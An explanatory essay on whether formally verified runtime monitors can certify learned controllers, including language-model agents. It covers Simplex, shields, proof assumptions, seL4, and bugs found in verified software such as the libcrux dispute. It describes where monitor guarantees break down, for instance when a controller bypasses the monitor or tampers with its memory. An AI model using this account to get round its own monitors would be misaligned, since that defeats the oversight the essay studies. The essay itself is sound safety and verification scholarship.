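# Can a formally verified monitor certify the safety of a learned controller?

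## What a monitor around a learned controller does, and what a proof about it states

In runtime assurance, a small, trusted component of a control system supervises a larger one that nobody has shown to be safe. The larger component is now often a learned controller, which is a neural network, language-model agent or other program whose behaviour comes from training. It acts on a controlled system (which control engineers call the plant), such as a car, an aircraft or the files on a computer. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, and a monitor between it and the plant lets the action through, changes it or hands control to a fallback, a simple controller that engineers have already argued is safe. In a car, the fallback may do nothing but brake.

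Engineers usually verify the monitor and the fallback because the learned controller is too big to verify. Formal verification means proving, typically with a computer checking every step, that a design has a stated property in every situation a mathematical model allows. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that takes its advice from a policy computed by optimisation. Writing that policy out in a formal model would have produced about half a trillion cases. A monitor only has to keep the system out of danger, not fly or drive it well. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex and doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes. The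 second advantage may matter more for a network retrained every few weeks. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

This arrangement is older than the current interest in learned controllers. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture to replace control software in factories and defence systems without stopping those systems or assuming that the new software was free of faults. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a trusted "safety unit" that stands between new application software and the rest of the system and can hold the equipment in a safe state. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless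 a controller keeps balancing it, and invited spectators to put bugs into the control program while it ran. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of his 2001 article. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a correctness proof for bubble sort, which is simple but slow, and none for a much faster program. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper also times the program and checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets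 the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is then correct whatever the fast program contains, and Sha remarks that a person could take the fast program's place.

Unlike sorting, control often has no quick test for whether an output, such as a steering or throttle command, is correct. Simplex therefore tests only whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the command. The recoverable set contains the states from which it could do so, and an action is viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay inside the region where the older laws could take over.

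The unverified controller can also be a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, installed less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet remaining. The rescue is good evidence that the arrangement can work in service, though a single case doesn't show how often such a system would fail.

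Today the same structure surrounds reinforcement-learned policies (controllers trained by trial, error and reward) and language-model planners. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, should attach to the gate rather than to whatever generates the proposals. Developers could then retrain or replace the learned part and keep the same safety case.

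### The form of the theorem

Proofs about these systems share a general form. For every controller, if the assumptions about the controlled system, the sensors, the computer and the attacker hold, then every run satisfies the safety property. Writing C for the controller, M for the monitor, F for the fallback, A for each group of assumptions and φ for the safety property:

**for all C: (A_system ∧ A_sensors ∧ A_computer ∧ A_attacker) ⇒ every run of C with M and F satisfies φ**

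The result is attractive because it holds for every controller C. The controller may be badly trained, hostile, or changed since yesterday, and the conclusion still holds because the proof does not depend on how the controller works. Wan and colleagues prove a probabilistic version, in which the chance of a safety violation over a fixed number of steps stays below the sum of the monitor's error probabilities and a residual risk from the design stage. Replacing the controller in the middle of a run, even with a malicious one, does not change that bound.

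The assumptions are to the left of the arrow, so the proof uses them without establishing them. Together they form the system model, a mathematical description of the controlled system, its sensors, its computer and its surroundings. The part of this model that limits what an attacker can do is called the threat model.

Assumptions about the controlled system include how it moves and how strong its brakes are. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that physical faults can cause such a deviation by changing the system's dynamics, so that the original Simplex design no longer fits. The sensor assumptions specify how closely the measured state matches the true one.

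Sha's requirements for the computer apply under a stated fault model. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the software around it, and the simple component must run on time and still function correctly. Wan and colleagues add a "no bypass" rule, which says that the controller can reach the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves that carry out commands) only through the monitor.

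The 1995 Simplex report describes a group of three computers that monitor one another. The design tolerates any number of errors in the complex control software, but it tolerates malicious behaviour only if it is confined to one of the three machines. The theorem's "for all C" therefore covers a programmer's mistakes but not an intruder who takes over two machines.

### A car and an obstacle

A car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at b = 6 m/s² and accelerate at a = 2 m/s². A learned controller chooses the acceleration, and a monitor checks the situation every T = 0.1 s. The monitor permits acceleration only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

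**d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv)**

and otherwise the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

The rule follows from a worst case. Once the monitor has let an action through, it may have no chance to intervene for a time T, and during that time the car may accelerate at its maximum. The car then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT. Full braking must do the rest. A car at speed u that brakes at b needs u²/(2b) to stop, so the total distance is

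**vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).**

Expanding the square turns the last term into v²/(2b) + (a/b)(vT + aT²/2), and collecting the terms gives the monitor's rule.

With the numbers above, the car covers 2.01 m in the first tenth of a second and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/12 = 34.00 m, so the threshold is 36.01 m. Suppose the car is exactly at the threshold and the learned controller accelerates fully. At the next check 34.00 m remain, but the rule requires 36.71 m at 20.2 m/s. The monitor switches to the fallback, which brakes for 3.37 s and stops the car exactly at the obstacle.

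At 35 m, the monitor would reject acceleration immediately, and the car would stop 1.67 m short of the obstacle. If the monitor had let the controller accelerate for that tenth of a second before full braking, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

To cover a whole drive rather than a single cycle, the proof also needs a condition that stays true through every cycle. Here that condition is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop within the remaining distance. The monitor's rule preserves this condition whenever the car accelerates. Full braking also preserves it, because it reduces the remaining distance and the required stopping distance by the same amount. As long as the condition holds, the car cannot pass the obstacle.

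Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved this design safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. Their theorem has the shape

**init → [(env; ctrl; plant)\*] guarantee**

which reads: from any permitted starting state, however often the cycle of surroundings, monitor and motion repeats, the guarantee holds. The learned controller appears inside "env" as a single instruction that picks any acceleration within fixed bounds. That instruction is the "for all C" of the general theorem, and it covers a textbook feedback law as well as a reinforcement-learned network. Speed, braking, acceleration and cycle time remain symbols throughout, so one proof serves every car whose values meet the stated conditions.

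"Env" also assumes that obstacles appear only where full braking can still stop the car in time, which at 20 m/s means at least 33.33 m away. If a pallet falls off a lorry 30 m ahead, the car brakes fully and still hits it at about 6.3 m/s. The theorem remains true because the logic discards any run that fails an assumption. The exclusion is reasonable, since no controller could have stopped this car in time. But the proof does not establish how often obstacles appear too close for the car to stop, so somebody has to find that out separately.

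Small choices in the model can matter as much. A less cautious monitor in the same paper uses the acceleration the controller has chosen instead of the maximum. With this monitor, a car coasting at 20 m/s needs 35.33 m. The obvious formula for the monitor underestimates the distance needed when a braking car stops partway through a cycle, because it treats the car as rolling backwards for the rest of the cycle. Attempting the proof exposes this error if the model covers every moment of the cycle, but the faulty formula becomes provable if the model covers only the ends of full cycles.

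*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) examines two more ways a faulty controller can be proved safe. The modelled environment may adapt to the controller, so that obstacles always move out of the way of a car that never brakes, or the assumptions may be so strict that they exclude every run in which the controller would have had to act. The prover works correctly in both cases. The paper gives conditions that prevent a proof for models with these two errors, but no general test of whether a model is correct, and its introduction says that no universal notion of a correct model exists.

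A controller can also be safe without being useful. The acceleration rule appeared earlier in Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), for a car approaching a stoplight, but the printed formula swaps the two positions. Read literally, it never lets a moving car accelerate before the light. The safety theorem still holds, even though the car can do little except brake. Platzer notes that a car that never moves would also satisfy the safety property, and separately states that the car can get somewhere.

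### Three senses of "certify"

Engineers use "certify" for a theorem about a model, for evidence about a real system, and for an authority's approval. An argument about monitors can shift between these meanings without anyone noticing.

The result for the braking car is complete as a theorem. Within the model, the monitor certifies the safety of any controller whose accelerations stay within the bounds. Wan and colleagues use "certified" in a related technical sense when they write of a "certified set" of actions, which is computed and involves no regulator. Platzer shows that such a result establishes little about the world until someone has justified the model. If you rename a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball as a model of a car, the proof still succeeds without making any car safer.

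Evidence concerns a particular car on particular roads. A proof can be part of that evidence, and Platzer lists among the advantages of logic that proofs can serve as readable evidence of correctness. But the braking proof is not enough by itself. Someone must also measure whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on a wet road with worn tyres, whether the monitor runs every 0.1 s, and how large the distance sensor's error can be. Hobbs and colleagues call such work model validation, the evaluation of how well a model represents reality. They reserve "assurance" for justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system works as intended.

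Approval is a decision that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. In Sha's flight-control example, the autopilot is approved to Level A, the highest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B. The flight guidance system, which issues the commands that steer the autopilot, is too complex for Level A and reaches only Level C, but the flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A. Approval criteria may also be numerical. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure by a probability of one in a billion. The braking theorem contains no probability, so any figure for how often its assumptions fail has to come from somewhere else.

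## How security proofs state their assumptions, and where verified software has failed

Computer security researchers have long written down the assumptions their proofs depend on, and recorded what went wrong when an assumption was false. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have had to contain programs they could not trust, and a learned controller poses the same problem.

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt a program makes to use a file, a region of memory or a device, and blocks any that the system's rules don't allow. He required that it be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

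A monitor around a learned controller needs the same properties. Wan and colleagues' no-bypass rule corresponds to Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor. Sha's rule that the simple component be isolated from faults is a weak form of tamper resistance. Security engineers also treat the supervised program much as the general theorem treats the controller C.

The comparison no longer holds once the monitor has blocked an action. If a reference monitor stops a program from reading a file, the file stays secret and nothing else has to happen. A car may still be travelling at 20 m/s after its monitor stops it from accelerating, so unlike Anderson's monitor, it needs a fallback and a recoverable set.

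### The seL4 kernel and its list of assumptions

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be as small as possible, and has about 10,000 lines of verified code. It is a useful model because its developers publish both their theorems and the conditions under which they hold.

According to the seL4 project, the C code of every verified configuration behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some configurations, further proofs extend this result to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Some configurations also have security proofs, which show that an application cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other applications' access to resources, or learn information without authorisation. These theorems include conditions on how the system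 is set up. Integrity, for example, holds only if supposedly isolated components have no write access to each other.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm processors this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct hardware access.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
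- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a consistent initial state.
- Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many devices, such as network cards, can do so too (direct memory access, or DMA), and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The drivers for such devices therefore need verification of their own.
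- For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow.

The correct behavior of virtual memory, which separates one program's memory from another's, is partly proved and partly assumed. The developers proved a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, but the prover could not check that the set was complete. They say openly that readers must trust them on this part.

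The developers argue that such a list is useful in itself because a reader can examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about these items before worrying about the prover.

One item on the list is false, as the developers acknowledge. Real processors leak information through timing. A processor reads recently used data faster from its cache than from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can sometimes infer what another program has been doing. A model in which memory operations take no time cannot represent this leak. The Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, exploited a related omission. Processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results but does not undo the changes to the cache, and an attacker can make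 those changes depend on a secret.

The confidentiality proof for seL4 remains valid, but it applies only to the channels in its model, which covers storage inside the kernel and excludes timing. Every step of the proof is correct, so rechecking it would never have revealed this omission, and somebody had to compare the model with a real processor to find it.

### Where people found faults in verified software

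In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. The record of verified software is easiest to understand by looking at which side of this boundary each fault was on.

Since the correctness proof for seL4 in 2009, the kernel's developers have found no functional defect in the verified code, but they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some test the verified code, to confirm that the specification describes what the developers wanted.

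That count comes from the people who built the kernel. Outsiders have tested other verified programs, most famously compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of work with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program computes a checksum of its own variables. The testers compile the same program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differs from the majority's is probably wrong. The method works only if every program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and 52 kinds of behaviour that the standard leaves open.

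The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. These included CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, but its wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. In a passage that the seL4 developers quote, the team says it found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler and that CompCert had none of them. In about six CPU-years of testing, the team found no wrong code from the version of CompCert under development in early 2011.

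This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, but it doesn't cover floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, which Csmith did not generate. Regehr, a member of the team, later pointed out that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor also need checking.

Yang and colleagues also mention an accident in Native Client, Google's system for confining untrusted programs. A routine rewrite of its C code introduced an operation whose result the C standard does not define. The standard lets compilers handle such operations in any way, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

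The most detailed count of faults by location comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and documentation, subjected the systems to random network and file-system faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

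| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and operating system (the "shim layer") | 11 | A Verdi server crashes when a client's request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification permits the system to carry out a request more than once |

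In more than eight months, including a deliberate search for protocol errors, the team found none in the verified protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors.

A bug in Chapar shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a real system. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer value. In the notation of the general theorem, one of the assumptions on the left of the implication was false, so the proof did not guarantee the conclusion.

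The connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the systems relied on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that concentrates its tests on that code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Their numbers don't measure how often the other trusted parts fail, because the study excluded faults in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware.

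### The dispute over libcrux and hpke-rs

In 2026 Cryspen, a formal-verification company, and its critic Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, disagreed publicly about how honestly Cryspen had described its verification boundary. Cryspen maintained libcrux, a cryptographic library in the programming language Rust, and hpke-rs, a library for public-key encryption. Parts of libcrux have proofs in F*, a language and prover for verified programs. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs in June, which is why some later pages name CE Labs instead of Cryspen.

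In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same secret seed on two kinds of Arm computer. On processors that lacked a particular instruction, the library ran unverified fallback code that corrupted the output of a hash function. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for fixing the fault without announcing it, and reported further findings.

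Kobeissi counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. The paper's abstract names five of the nine, and the company's posts describe the other four.

| Fault in unverified code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wrong substitute for a missing Arm instruction | Corrupted hashes, and so wrong keys and signatures |
| Byte-order mismatch between versions for different processors | Real decryption failures in the Signal messenger's post-quantum protocol |
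| No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can force a predictable key |
| Message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages | The library reuses a value that must never repeat, which can expose messages |
| No standard form for one type of signature (ECDSA) | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
| Key generation alters a random seed too early | The key space shrinks from 256 to 251 bits |
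| Wrapper mishandles an error from the decryption routine | One malformed message crashes the process |
| Signature verifier uses nearly double the correct size limit or more | The size check never rejects anything |
| Signature verifier checks the previous count instead of the current one | The verifier can accept malformed signatures |

The faults differ greatly in severity. RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust software, rates the counter error as high severity, while Symbolic Software accepts that 251 bits still resist a brute-force search. The decryption crash occurred at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The verified routine correctly returned an error when it received a bad message, but the code around it stopped the program instead of passing the error on.

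Karthikeyan Bhargavan, then Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan concedes that verified libraries have bugs, but says that these appear in platform code, wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components have stayed free of them. The main evidence is HACL*, an older library on which Bhargavan also worked. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*, alongside 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C. Bhargavan writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. The article also describes libcrux as a young library in pre-release, names the tools that users still have to trust, and says that Cryspen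 does not guarantee the compiled programs against side channels.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day and disputed that sentence with three findings. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) added a fourth a week later. These are the four vulnerabilities that Kobeissi locates in specification and proof code.

The decompression specification contains a wrong constant. ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, stores some numbers in compressed form. To restore a d-bit number x, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before discarding the remainder does the rounding:

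**⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋**

The libcrux specification adds 1664 instead, which is the right constant for compression. For d = 1 and x = 0, its formula gives 832 rather than 0. The two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, and on 640 of the 2,048 inputs for d = 11, although Symbolic Software writes that they disagree on every input for d = 11 as well. The Rust code that users run has the correct constant.

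The encryption specification omits a conversion in one of the two places where encryption needs it. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first putting them into another form with the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. The program has to convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. The Rust code performs the omitted conversion, and the English comment above the code describes it correctly.

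The serialisation proof includes a false lemma (an auxiliary theorem), which states that each 12-bit number unpacked by a particular function fits into a single bit. A prover should reject this, but checking the file was slow, so the default build settings made F* accept it unchecked. Symbolic Software found no automated job that changed the setting. Cryspen's status table listed the file as verified, although the comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

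The build also skipped the proofs that should have linked the Rust code to the decompression and encryption specifications. A complete check would have exposed both errors by failing, because correct code cannot match a wrong specification.

The multiplication specification covers AVX2, a set of instructions that Intel-compatible processors use to handle many numbers at once. One definition should multiply x by y but returns x² instead. Cryspen's developers hid this definition from the automatic solver and supplied unproved statements that describe ordinary multiplication. The definition contradicts those statements, and contradictory premises allow a proof of anything, so Symbolic Software calls the resulting proofs unsound. Its post gives no example of an incorrect program that passed verification for this reason, and the processors multiply correctly.

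None of the four findings includes a wrong result from running code. They are therefore consistent with Bhargavan's sentence if "verified code" means executable code whose proofs F* has checked, but not if it also includes specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's own account of HACL* lists two specification errors among that project's bugs. A user who relied on the status table would also have had good reason to feel misled.

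The companies disagree about whether all the code is reverified before a change is merged. Bhargavan writes that it must be before Cryspen merges any change to the repository. Symbolic Software reports that the default settings skip the slow files and that nothing overrides those settings. Bhargavan wrote before the four findings came out, and no later title on Cryspen's blog suggests a reply to them. Both companies sell services in this field, so each has a commercial interest in the dispute.

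Kobeissi found the same types of boundary failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how systematically their developers documented the boundary, ran the proofs automatically and explained what the proofs covered. Kobeissi's follow-up, *Verification Facade* (2026), describes further gaps that can arise when a tool translates program code into the prover's language.

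Cryspen changed some of its practices. The libcrux *Security Policy* commits Cryspen to publishing an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards. The libcrux documentation marks the verification status of each component, and its page on the ML-DSA signature method lists field arithmetic, polynomial arithmetic and serialisation as verified. That list does not include the code that decides whether to accept or reject a signature, which contained the two verifier faults in the table.

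### What carries over to learned controllers

The most useful habit is writing down the threat model. For the braking car, it would specify whether an attacker can feed false distances to the sensor, slow the monitor's clock or send commands straight to the motor. The braking theorem does not cover a network that can write to the monitor's memory.

Developers can also publish the verification boundary, ideally as a list that their tools generate from the proofs they have run. A list kept by hand can differ from the build settings for months, as the libcrux status table shows. The list should also cover the specification, which someone other than its writer should compare with whatever it is meant to describe.

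Every trusted component needs to be identified and tested. In a car, the shim layer corresponds to the code that converts sensor readings into a distance and a speed, and the code that converts a braking decision into brake pressure. The findings of Fonseca and colleagues suggest that testers should start with this code.

AI systems are making proofs much cheaper to produce. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. People first had to supply the interface specifications, called contracts, and a library of trusted facts. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use vector instructions. Tools like this leave developers with little reason to skip proofs that are slow to write by hand,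 but they don't help if a person writes the wrong constant into a contract.

Other conditions in verified security software do not hold for a vehicle or a chemical plant. People designed almost everything that a model of a cryptographic library describes. A reader found the decompression error by comparing one line of the specification with a published standard. No document defines how a worn tyre grips a wet road, and measurements of the grip give a range that shifts with wear and temperature.

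Testers of physical systems also lack the shortcut that made Csmith effective. Yang and colleagues could compare several compilers that were all supposed to implement the same language, but a road has no second implementation against which to check a model of it. Drawing up a complete list of assumptions is harder too. The seL4 developers could do it because a computer has a limited number of documented interfaces, and even there the model left out cache timing. There is no similar limit on what a vehicle can encounter, since almost any object could end up on the road.

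The security record applies more directly to a learned controller that acts on a digital system, such as a language-model agent working on a computer's files. People specified the file system, and a reference monitor can enforce a rule about who may write to which file. It is much harder to specify which permitted changes would do harm.

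## What the monitor proof establishes inside its model

No monitor can enforce every rule, however precisely the rule is written. A monitor observes only the current run, so it can't compare that run with others that might have happened instead. It also can't undo what has already happened, which is why a monitor in a car has to forbid more than collisions.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

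Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if:

- each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever other runs look like;
- a run that has broken the rule stays illegal however it continues;
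- every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which informally means that nothing bad ever happens. One example is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether a read has occurred. But Schneider warns that the rule has its intended meaning only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones.

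A rule that nobody may wait forever for a resource is not a safety property. However long a program has kept a user waiting, it may still serve that user, so the monitor could never correctly halt it for breaking this rule.

Rules about information flow fail the condition on single runs because they concern sets of runs, and a monitor observes only one. Suppose a program must not reveal a secret bit, and in one run the bit is 1 and the program prints 1. The program may have copied the bit, or it may print 1 every time. Only a run in which the bit is 0 could show which. Halting the program can also reveal the bit, if the monitor halts it only when the bit is 1. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but it will then block harmless messages too. seL4's confidentiality proof avoids this limit because it is based on the kernel's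 code and so covers all of the kernel's runs.

A monitor in a vehicle replaces a bad command instead of halting the program, which Schneider regards as much the same thing. But Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also hold actions back and release them later. Suppose every session must include an audit log entry. The monitor can hold back the program's actions, let the program continue as if they had taken effect, and release them all once the entry arrives. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule, because a session without an audit entry is illegal so far but could still become legal.

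A monitor can hold actions back only if their effects can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue, so the monitor has to release the email first. They add that some actions have a different effect when they happen later. Nearly every driving command is like this, so the extra power to delay actions is of little use in a car.

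*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalised a limit that matters more for machines. It distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three minutes. This rule is a safety property, but a clock tick breaks it, and the monitor can't prevent the tick.

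The main theorem gives the exact conditions under which a monitor can enforce a rule. In every illegal run, the action that ruled out any legal continuation must be one that the monitor could have refused. A computer must be able to decide whether a finite run still has a legal continuation, and the empty run must be legal.

When a car is a metre from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, refusing a command can no longer prevent a collision. The monitor has to refuse an earlier command, so it enforces a rule about commands that is stricter than "do not collide". Engineers have to prove that no run that obeys this rule ends in a collision, and for that they need a model of how commands move the car. Simplex, shields and control barrier functions are different ways of finding the stricter rule and proving that it works.

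### Simplex: switching on a recoverable set

The simplest Simplex monitor described by Hobbs and colleagues needs four inputs:

- a model F, which gives the next state F(x, u) when the system is in state x and receives command u;
- the set of allowed states, such as those in which the car has not hit anything;
- a fallback controller;
- a recoverable set of allowed states, which the system never leaves while the fallback is in control.

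At each step the monitor computes F(x, u) for the command the learned controller proposes. If the result is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it uses the fallback's command.

The theorem is that a system which starts in the recoverable set never leaves it, whatever the controller proposes. Suppose the system is in the set now. If the monitor passes on the proposed command, the next state is F(x, u), which the monitor has just found to be in the set. If it uses the fallback, the next state is in the set because the fallback never leads out of it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

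The braking rule for the car is one instance. Another, adapted from Hobbs and colleagues, applies to a spacecraft that moves straight towards an object and can speed up or brake at up to 1 m/s². The spacecraft can stop in time if its speed v and its distance d from the object satisfy v² ≤ 2d, and the states that satisfy this inequality form the recoverable set. Suppose the monitor acts every 0.1 s and the learned controller always commands full acceleration.

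At 8 m and 4 m/s, full acceleration would bring the spacecraft to 7.595 m and 4.1 m/s. That state is outside the recoverable set because 4.1² = 16.81 is more than 2 × 7.595 = 15.19, so the monitor brakes instead.

The proof relies on the model F for the premise that the next state is F(x, u). The claim that the fallback never leaves the recoverable set also depends on F, because engineers calculate that set from F.

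For a system with many variables, engineers often can't calculate a large recoverable set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays within the allowed states and ends in a small region where the system can remain safe forever. For example, a car can park, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such predictions become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer. A simulation also computes only separate points on the path, so it does not prove that the system stays safe between them.

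### Black-box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the fallback

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that someone has proved safe, and there is no direct method for building one for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. ("CPS" means cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) The fallback in this design can also be a neural network and can be wrong.

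The learned controller proposes a single command. The fallback extends it into a plan, a list of commands that starts with the proposed one and repeats the last one forever. A car's plan might be to steer to the side of the road and then keep the brakes on. The monitor uses the model to check whether the plan would keep the system safe forever under every disturbance the model allows. If so, the monitor stores this plan in place of the old one. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan. In either case, the monitor then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

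The proof is another induction. The monitor must start with one plan that is safe forever. After it carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state onwards, and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. It therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce.

Here the proof depends on the model for the claim that the rest of the plan is safe from the next state onwards, which is true only if the model allows that next state. A gust stronger than any disturbance in the model can put an aircraft in a state that the check of the stored plan did not cover. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model too burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one too. But their design adds work for the computer, which has to check plans while the system is moving.

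In a test of the design, neural networks steered simulated F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the monitor. With the monitor, all 15 aircraft crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

A monitor that rejects every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the learned controller can keep full control, but only under demanding conditions. Each of its commands must leave some safe plan available, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognise every safe plan. A neural network that proposes plans will probably miss some safe ones, and the monitor will then override harmless commands.

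### Shields: solving a game on a finite model

Most of the computation for a shield happens before the controller starts to run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from two inputs. One is the safety rule, written as an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and enters a forbidden state if the run breaks the rule. Because the automaton has memory, the rule can be something like "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The other input is a finite model listing every state that could follow each action.

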